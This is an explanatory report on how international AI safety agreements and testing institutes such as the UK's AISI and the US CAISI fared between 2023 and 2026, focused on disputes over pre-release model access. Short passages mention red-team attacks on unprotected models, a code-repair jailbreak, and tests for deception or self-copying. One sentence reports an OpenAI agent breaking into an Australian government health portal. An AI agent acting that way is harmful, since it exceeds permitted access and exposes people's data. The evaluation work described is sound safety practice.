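# How International AI Safety Agreements and Institutes Last, Break Down and Recover

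## What are these agreements and institutes, and what counts as a breakdown?

Since 2023, governments have cooperated on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through legally non-binding arrangements. They have signed statements of intent, founded national institutes to test AI models, and asked the companies that build the models to give the institutes access. The leading companies have largely agreed. Any of the parties can stop without breaking a law, so whether this cooperation lasts depends on something other than legal duty.

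### What the institutes do

The institutes began in Britain, where the government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States also announced its own institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the three as technical bodies inside government with a narrow mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to Tom's Hardware, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The administration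 renamed it again in 2026, as described below.

The institutes' central work is evaluation, which means setting a model a range of tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government listed four things to test: whether a model helps people attack computer systems or acquire weapons, what harm it does in society at large, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and whether it might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself. It also said the institute would not regulate, certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The institute's findings therefore have an effect only if somebody else acts on them, such as a developer who fixes a safeguard or a minister who changes a policy.

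Companies also test their own models. The government argued that it should test them again because outsiders cannot verify a company's results, and because tests related to national security require secret knowledge that only states hold.

All this requires pre-release access, meaning a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before launch. An institute can still find faults after launch, but by then, as eWeek pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it has missed the chance for the developer to change the safeguards before release. Depth of access matters as much as timing. A model's refusal of a dangerous request doesn't show whether it could have carried it out, so developers often give testers versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025),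 Anthropic described giving both institutes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the live scores from its filters. Testers used this access, which ordinary customers don't have, to develop attacks on the unprotected model and then refine them against each added defence.

Anthropic says it agrees to voluntary government testing because governments know things it does not about cyberattack, intelligence analysis and how hostile actors plan, and because their feedback improved its defences. This is a company's public account of its own good conduct, but the specific repairs it lists give the account some support. Araujo and colleagues add that a firm that turns away a government body may invite stronger enforcement later. That motive weakens once regulation looks unlikely, whereas useful feedback keeps its value whoever is in office. Some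 critics whom Araujo and colleagues cite also worry that cosy voluntary testing itself reduces support for regulation. In Britain, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, developers can withdraw access at any time, and Parliament had passed no law requiring it by early 2026.

### Three layers of cooperation

The top layer consists of agreements and talks between governments. Governments usually sign a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intentions that is normally not legally binding. The United States and the United Kingdom signed one on 1 April 2024. This layer also includes talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, as well as an incident channel, an agreed line that governments use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The American name for the dialogue with China uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for advanced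 AI. ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* that an executive order now directs federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

Below the level of ministers, staff at different institutes compare methods, share findings and sometimes test the same model together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites two joint American and British tests from late 2024, which examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

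The remaining layer consists of agreements between an institute and a developer. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) explains that these are not legally binding and cover testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that NIST had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the administration's priorities.

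Good work may draw on every layer at once. When Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their testing in 2025, the AI Security Institute thanked them in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* for providing unpublished tools and safeguard details, and also credited the partnership with CAISI.

But one layer can also break down while others continue. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had judged them secure. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. AISI lost access to new models, so the breakdown appeared between the institute and the developers, although a government had caused it. The two governments kept talking, and Bloomberg's account, which NDTV Profit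 carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, mentions neither a withdrawal from the 2024 memorandum nor a rupture between the two countries' institutes.

### Kinds of breakdown

An agreement can remain valid for years after anyone last acted on it. Records of activity, such as meetings held, models tested, staff exchanged and money spent, help show whether it is still working. The 2024 memorandum can also be judged against its own commitments. Computer Weekly's *US and UK agree AI safety collaboration* reports that the two institutes committed to at least one joint test, on a publicly accessible model, and to exploring exchanges of personnel. The joint tests of late 2024 went beyond the first commitment, since neither model had yet been released, but they don't show whether the institutes explored personnel exchanges.

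Texts are also a poor guide because outsiders often cannot read them. NIST kept its 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic private because of "commercial sensitivities", a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW for *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

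A suspension stops cooperation but leaves the underlying agreement in place. Regular work ceases on a particular date, usually with an instruction or a stated reason, and no party renounces the text. Britain's loss of access in September 2026 fits this description. In a withdrawal, a party goes further and declares that it is leaving. The evidence is the declaration, or a name missing from the next list of members. Non-binding agreements may have few recorded withdrawals, because a government that wants to leave one can simply stop attending.

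Cooperation lapses when it ends through disuse or expiry, without anyone deciding to end it. A lapse is hard to date, but the signs include a renewal date that passed unmarked, a yearly meeting that nobody called, or a budget line that disappeared. A lack of public news is weak evidence of a lapse, because much testing is confidential. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen. Meetings are easier to observe, and they show that the institutes' network did not lapse after it changed its name in December 2025. The UK government reported in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain became the network's coordinator at that time. Members have since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice, which the AI Security Institute presented in *International evaluation best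 practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

Hollowing out happens to bodies rather than texts. An institute loses its staff, access, mandate or partners but continues to exist, sometimes under a new name. The useful evidence is headcounts, budgets, senior vacancies and the list of models the institute actually received, and these signs may well conflict. CAISI is the current example. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, on the aggregator Head Topics, reported that it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, after one appointee lasted days and the next a few months. In November, *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, reported that a White House office had asked the centre's staff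 to report to it informally.

The centre was still producing work, however. It helped to write federal guidance on incidents in AI training and testing, and its partnership with the company Scale AI produced a benchmark on chemistry risks, as FedScoop described in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This looks more like trouble with leadership and independence than like an institute that exists only in name, but outsiders would take longer to notice a shortage of staff or of access to models.

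A narrower remit is even weaker evidence of a breakdown. When the UK institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, complained to Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. The institute had lost part of its mandate, but seven months later Anthropic described the institute's deep access to the company's systems.

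Restoration means that the practical cooperation that had stopped has resumed, whether or not anyone writes new terms. Announcing that it will resume is not enough. On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that AISI would again be able to test the latest models before release. Cooperation is restored when the institute receives a new model early enough for its findings to matter.

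### Three explanations of what lasts

One explanation, based on interests, is that cooperation continues as long as each side gains more from it than from stopping. When one side would lose much more than the other if cooperation stopped, the relationship is called asymmetric dependence. Britain, for example, has a well-funded testing body but relies on American companies for the models it tests. Narayan told Bloomberg that such reliance means "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Losses can also come from outside AI through issue linkage, in which a government makes cooperation on one matter depend on conduct in another, such as trade.

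A party's interests also include the future benefits of cooperation. Theorists measure how much these matter with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the party values the next round of cooperation relative to the present one. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to a government, and breaking off would bring 50 at once but end the arrangement for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the later years together are worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 90. Adding this year's 10 makes 100, so staying is better than leaving. With a factor of 0.5, the later years are worth only 10 and the total is 20, so leaving is better. A government that expects to lose office soon, or thinks the technology will soon make the arrangement pointless, may act as if its discount factor were low.

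If interests decide whether cooperation lasts, it should change as its benefits and drawbacks change. For example, it should weaken when a new model becomes too sensitive to share and recover when that worry eases, even if the officials and the agreement's text stay the same. A long period in which incentives changed sharply but cooperation did not would count against this view.

Another explanation is design, meaning the length of the term, notice periods, fixed meetings, a secretariat, a protected budget and a procedure for disputes. It predicts that arrangements with firmer terms outlast similar ones without them. This is hard to test because it requires a pair of arrangements that are under the same pressure and differ mainly in their terms, and governments tend to write firm terms where they already mean to cooperate. An arrangement may then last because of that intention rather than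 its terms. Funding offers a modest comparison. The UK founding paper promised its institute yearly funding for the rest of the decade, subject to continued need, while Araujo and colleagues recorded $10 million for the American institute in 2024/25.

The last possible explanation is personal ties. Officials of different governments who work together below the level of leaders form what scholars call transgovernmental ties, and learn whom to call and whom to trust. If these ties determine how well governments cooperate, cooperation should weaken when a director leaves and strengthen when a trusted counterpart arrives, even if the incentives and the paperwork stay the same. A mid-term resignation is a better test of this than a change of government, which replaces the people and the policy together.

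All three can be at work in one episode. *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, from LBC, relayed a newspaper report that the American reversal of October 2026 followed lobbying by Narayan. That suggests personal contact helped, though lobbying succeeds more easily with people who have their own reasons to agree. Design can also strengthen personal ties, since an agreement that requires two meetings a year gives officials regular chances to get to know each other.

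### The main testing and network arrangements, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Arrangement or change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | UK and US announce AI safety institutes | Araujo and colleagues |
| February 2024 | Japan founds its institute | Araujo and colleagues |
| 1 April 2024 | US and UK sign a memorandum on AI safety testing | Computer Weekly |
| May 2024 | UK and Canada form a partnership on the science of AI safety | Araujo and colleagues |
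| August 2024 | US institute signs access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Jackson |
| 21 November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes is launched | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2025 | UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Fortune |
| June 2025 | US institute becomes CAISI | Tom's Hardware |
| December 2025 | Network takes a new name, with the UK as coordinator | UK government |
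| 5 May 2026 | CAISI adds agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| August 2026 | White House finalises a voluntary testing framework, unpublished | CBS News |
| September 2026 | US has developers withhold new models from AISI | NDTV Profit |
| 12 October 2026 | UK announces the return of pre-release access | NDTV Profit |
| By late October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | FedScoop |
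| November 2026 | Press reports that CAISSI staff answer informally to the White House | PBS News |

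## What happened when Washington held new models back from British testers in 2026?

The United States restricted foreign access to new American AI models twice in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department used a legal order that applied to every foreign national and lasted eighteen days. In September, the White House made a request concerning AISI, which Washington reversed the following month, according to British accounts. Letters from members of Congress describe the June restriction in some detail. Accounts of the September one come largely from anonymous officials and from British ministers, who had reasons to play down the loss of access and then to take credit for its return.

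### The June order

Until the summer, Britain had better access to new models than its neighbours. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to 12 chosen American companies and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing. AISI tested the model and published an assessment. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Politico spoke to officials from eight other European cybersecurity agencies. Only the German agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

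In June AISI again had early access, this time to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for general use. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

By the time the minister spoke, no customer could use either model. On 12 June the Commerce Department had directed Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes eighteen days of private negotiation. A defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department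 lifted the controls on 30 June.

The department cited national security. Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company called the technique narrow and said rival models already offered the same capability, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Security professionals then wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, asking them to lift the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* reports their argument that the order took a useful tool from defenders while attackers could turn to other models, including Chinese ones.

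The order's legal basis was also open to question. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to commerce department on frontier model export controls* (2026), dated 18 June, asked whether the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence uses, what facts supported applying it, and whether officials had carried out the required consultation and public notice. But Anthropic had complied immediately, before anyone could test the order on these points.

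The order probably did little damage to British pre-release testing, because AISI had already examined both models. Its larger effect was political. The Commons science committee cited it as a sign of Britain's precarious position. Computer Weekly reported that the committee criticised the government's view that Britain could have leverage without owning the whole chain of technology. Anthropic also learned that Washington could take its products off the market in an afternoon, which is relevant to how free it was to refuse an informal request three months later.

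### Mythos 5.1 and the director's letter

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved organisations in the United States. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not submitted the model to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related fear that Washington alone would review the most advanced models.

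Ministers avoided the subject in public. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about the report in the Commons on 9 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that the Cabinet Office had pointed to AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release only a week earlier.

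AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, was more direct in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, acknowledging that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear at launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so AISI had not been singled out. He added that the institute spoke to Anthropic and other developers every day.

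De Zoete also wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint, and gave Astra as an example. By that standard, AISI can miss some models as long as it tests those that mark a large advance, so an update numbered 5.1 may not matter much. But Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than a public model, which made it more useful to testers. Testing Astra could show AISI how far the industry had advanced, but it could not reveal faults specific to Anthropic's model.

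Members of Parliament had limited means of checking any of this. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and then offered a date during the parliamentary recess. The meeting concerned an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, did not mention Mythos. Still, the complaint shows that even the legislators who scrutinise the institute found it hard to reach.

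### The request

Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York on 22 September. During the trip he argued for a single set of global AI principles and a leading role in safety for Britain's AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the American government had tested them.

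Two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, told Politico that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment when Reuters asked, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

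Unlike the June order, the request has not been tied to any law, and the companies were free to refuse it. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report, says they had to choose between withholding their models from one of the best-resourced government testers in the world and risking the White House's anger. After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to take that risk seriously.

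The senior official described an order of testing in which the United States went first and its partners followed. Later reports overstated this by calling it a "ban", but AISI may not have been much better off than under one. If the American review finished a day before launch, the British testers would receive the model too late to influence its safeguards, even though the White House had kept its word.

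The number of models AISI lost access to is unclear. Mythos 5.1 is the only one that British officials have acknowledged. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly understood the request to cover these models too, but neither company confirmed that. Reuters reported in October that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, published in The Indian Express).

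| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's access, as far as is public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Tested | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | Access before release | Hansard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested before release | ITPro |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access at launch | ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly held back, unconfirmed | Kelly |
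| Gemini 4 Argon | By 12 October | Under evaluation | The Indian Express |

### Did the request keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI?

Reports differ on whether Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1 because of the American request. LBC stated in October that it did, while Mint had written in September only that the company appeared to have followed the request. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given no explanation.

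Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before the request became public, but the White House may have made the request well before Politico learned of it, so the dates do not settle the matter. The senior official said that putting American testing first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy already applied on 1 September.

Anthropic's launch announcement supports the same conclusion. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which the company said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The government therefore already had some say in who received the model. But Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, which is more than a request about one British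 institute would have required. It may simply have wanted to avoid a repeat of June.

Anthropic probably held Mythos 5.1 back to suit the government, but this particular request has not been shown to be the cause. The date of the request and the company's correspondence with the cyber director's office would help show whether it was, but neither is public.

The official's claim about "every new frontier model" also needs checking against Astra, which AISI tested before release. Perhaps American agencies finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to test it too. If so, the policy allowed pre-release testing in Britain, and the problem with Mythos 5.1 was timing or that model's sensitivity. Or the policy may have been newer and looser than the official suggested. The order in which the two governments tested Astra would show which explanation is right, but neither has published it.

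### The reasons each side gave

The American official said that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received them. This makes sense, because a model that finds software flaws quickly is most dangerous before the owners of the software have fixed them, and every additional holder adds some risk of a leak. Repairs can take weeks, so a government will want a head start. Narayan said in October that two British government pilots had used advanced AI to find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and that a central monitoring service had cut the time needed to fix a weakness from 50 days to eight.

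But the argument equally supports Britain's wish for early access, since British systems stay exposed while the Americans fix theirs. It is also a weaker reason to withhold a model from a small testing institute than to delay a general release. The official's second reason, "Because they're American companies", is unrelated to repairs and amounts to a claim that the government of the country where a model is built should see it first.

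The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone. An incident disclosed the same week lent some support to this argument. Australian officials said on 23 September that an agent from the American company OpenAI had broken into an Australian government health data portal in June and gained access to files.

This shows that other countries have a stake in good testing, but not that British staff must do it, or must do it before the Americans finish, particularly if Washington would share what it found. Britain's better argument is that a second team finds things that the first one misses. Anthropic gave that argument some support in 2025, when it wrote that sustained work with outside teams, including both governments' institutes, had uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations could. Britain also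 had a political interest, because Burnham's offer of the country as an "honest broker" on AI depended partly on AISI's access.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

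At Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said that Britain had been working with the American government and the developers "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The word "retain" was consistent with the government's position that it had never lost access on any wide scale. NDTV Profit, carrying Bloomberg's report, described the announcement as the reversal of an American policy.

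AISI's access to Google's Gemini 4 Argon is weak evidence that the reversal had taken effect. Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic, and no account of the request mentions Google, so AISI might have received Argon even if the White House had changed nothing. Narayan did not say that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or any other new model from the two companies that had been asked to hold back.

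None of the reports from those two days quotes an American official confirming the reversal, although a senior official had anonymously explained the original request. The evidence that Washington withdrew the request is a newspaper report and a statement by Narayan, the British minister. This is good evidence that Britain believed it had an assurance, since Narayan would have looked foolish if OpenAI or Anthropic had contradicted him. It does not show what Washington had agreed to, for how long or on what conditions.

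### Why Washington changed course

The most common explanation is Narayan's lobbying, which the Telegraph reported and other outlets repeated. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, a Press Association report, stated it without giving a source. Narayan was giving his first speech since recently gaining a seat at the Cabinet table, so he and his colleagues had good reason to present the outcome as his success. None of the reports says whom he lobbied, when, or what he offered. The account would be considerably stronger if an American official described being persuaded, or if a dated record showed a meeting followed by new instructions to the companies.

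Narayan mentioned a summit that King Charles III held for AI industry and government leaders on 17 September at Dumfries House in Scotland. Scripps News' *The king and AI* (2026) shows that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was among the guests. According to Bloomberg, Narayan credited the gathering with securing the breakthrough. But the sentence that The Tribune quotes from his speech only lists Dumfries House and the United Nations meetings in New York as places where Britain had worked on the problem over several weeks.

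The timing makes it less likely that the summit was the decisive cause. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reported that it ended without any commitments. A week later, a senior American official was still defending the policy to Politico. The White House had made the request, so Britain had to persuade officials there rather than the summit's industry guests. The summit may still have helped if company executives later argued Britain's case in Washington, but there is no evidence of such conversations.

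Another possibility is that American agencies finished their review. This explanation best fits the official's description of the policy, since a rule that the United States tests first should give partners access once the testing is done. The June controls also ended after less than three weeks, when the department and Anthropic settled the matter. But no one has announced that a review of Mythos 5.1 was complete. The Telegraph also reported that developers could share models before release, which sounds like a change in the rule itself rather than clearance for a few models that had been held back.

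The United States may also have decided that it benefits from British testing. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and AISI's findings help American companies repair their products. But this was equally true on 1 September, so it cannot by itself explain why the policy changed in October. This explanation works only if some new event made outside testing more valuable. The Australian break-in is a candidate, but officials disclosed it the day before Politico's report, and no American official has linked it to the reversal.

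Reuters interpreted the reversal as part of a wider softening of US policy on international AI safety, noting that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The two decisions came within days of each other, which gives that interpretation some support. But the administration could require developers to report incidents to Washington and still keep their models from foreigners. Trump had also rejected global regulation only weeks earlier, and Bloomberg described AISI's new access as preferential. If the administration had softened towards international testing in general, institutes in Canada or Japan would probably have benefited too, but none of the reports of the reversal mentions them.

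Washington's handling of the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic could distinguish between some of these accounts. If Washington had merely completed a review, it would hold the new model back until it had completed another. If it had changed the rule, AISI would receive the model at about the same time as American testers. If the change was a personal favour to Narayan, it might not last after he or his American contacts left their jobs.

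A combination of two accounts seems most plausible on present evidence. The American policy was always meant to end in sharing, so Washington gave up little by relenting, and British pressure may explain why it relented in October and for Britain in particular. The first account supports the view that shared interests sustain cooperation, and the second gives some weight to personal ties. The written terms between the two countries had little visible role, since none of the accounts describes either government invoking the 2024 memorandum or any procedure for settling disputes.

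### How permanent is the outcome?

Reporters asked Narayan on 12 October how long the arrangement would last. He warned that Britain had to be clear-eyed about relying on someone else's technology, and described its relationship with the United States as long-standing and built on trust. He then said the conversations Britain had held made him very confident that AISI would be able to test "the latest generation of models".

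He was promising less than it may seem, because his confidence covered the models of that moment and rested on conversations, and he did not mention a written commitment. In the same speech he said he would not accept a future in which Britain depended on technologies it could not understand or control. He also recalled Britain's first factory inspectors, appointed in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without a state able to enforce them. AISI has almost the opposite problem, since it has the expertise but lacks the law.

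Since then, no public report has named a new OpenAI or Anthropic model that AISI tested before launch, or one that either company withheld from it. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI had warned him, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he had spoken two days earlier to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The prime minister therefore listens to the institute, but this is weak evidence about whether it has access to new models before launch, because AISI could have based its warning on published research and conversations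 with developers.

The silence is hard to interpret, because the British government prefers not to discuss individual tests. In January a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Gemini 3 from Google DeepMind. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. If AISI published an evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model launched after 12 October, and gave the date testing began, that would be the first public proof that access had returned.

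## How have the institutes and their network survived changes of government?

Both institutes behind the 2024 memorandum are still operating after the governments that founded them left office. Britain's Conservatives lost power in July 2024, and the Biden administration left office the following January. Each new government kept its country's institute, removed "safety" from the name and narrowed the range of risks the institute studied. The two institutes fared similarly for about a year, until the spring of 2026, when models such as Mythos became so good at hacking that senior American officials wanted more control over the testing. Since then, Britain's AISI has gained money and influence, while its American counterpart has lost two directors, its public reports and some of its independence, all under the same administration that had renamed it a year earlier.

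### The refusal in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom both signalled a change of direction at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Neither signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which was signed by about sixty countries, including France, India and China.

Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and the American government disliked the declaration's general direction. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but found it unclear on how global governance would work in practice. It also complained that the text said too little about national security, the subject it cared about most. Some critics suspected that Britain was simply following the United States, which the British government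 denied.

Technical cooperation continued anyway. The declaration was not binding and set up no testing, so refusing to sign it did not disrupt the institutes' work. Both institutes kept examining the same companies' models, and their international network ran a joint test the same month as the summit.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Trump revoked Biden's directives on AI within a week of returning to office, but his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute instead of closing it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. The US Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported Lutnick's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise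 of national security". But NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside NIST and serve as industry's main contact in government for testing.

The mandate changed more than the location did. Under Biden the institute worked on standards to make AI models transparent, robust and reliable. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds that the centre was to check foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and help resist what the administration saw as overreach by foreign regulators. CAISI therefore took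 on new work as well as losing some. Resisting foreign rules was also hard to reconcile with its membership of a network that includes the European Commission, which writes such rules.

Observers immediately disagreed about what the change meant. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), at the Harvard Kennedy School, thought it marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

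MacKenzie's reading proved more accurate over the following year. CAISI kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in renegotiated form, and continued testing. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom the Biden administration had appointed head of AI safety at the institute, still held that post in mid-2026. The centre still receives $10 million, as it did in 2024/25, but it now has agreements with five companies instead of two, so its average budget per company has fallen from $5 million to $2 million.

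### The White House moves in

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Information reported the invitation, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report, relayed it in October.

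The next sign of trouble came when CAISI's May announcement of its three new agreements with developers disappeared from the Commerce Department's site within a week. Reuters asked why and got no immediate answer, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Unnamed sources later said that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI. The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, and neither report suggests that any of the companies stopped supplying models.

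In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out that order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that CAISI was still testing internally, but that a new national security memorandum named security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. The pause has lasted longer than its stated purpose would suggest, since the White House finalised its testing framework in August and CAISI had still not resumed its reports in November.

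The June controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed how little influence the centre had. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly gave officials a briefing on what it could do or received one. Transformer concluded that the findings mattered little compared with the views of advisers and business leaders the president listened to. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned on 21 July after three months in the job and that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

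The president and commerce secretary who had kept the institute in 2025 were still in office, so none of this followed from a change of government. The cause was a change in the models. Their test results could now affect whether a company was allowed to sell a powerful hacking tool, so a larger number of powerful people cared about CAISI's work, and its position became less secure. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security officials to have more say over testing, while OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role. Companies may have preferred a civilian tester they knew to security officials who could delay a launch.

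In June the House science committee approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre by decree, but it would not by itself have kept Burns in his post or required anyone to act on test results.

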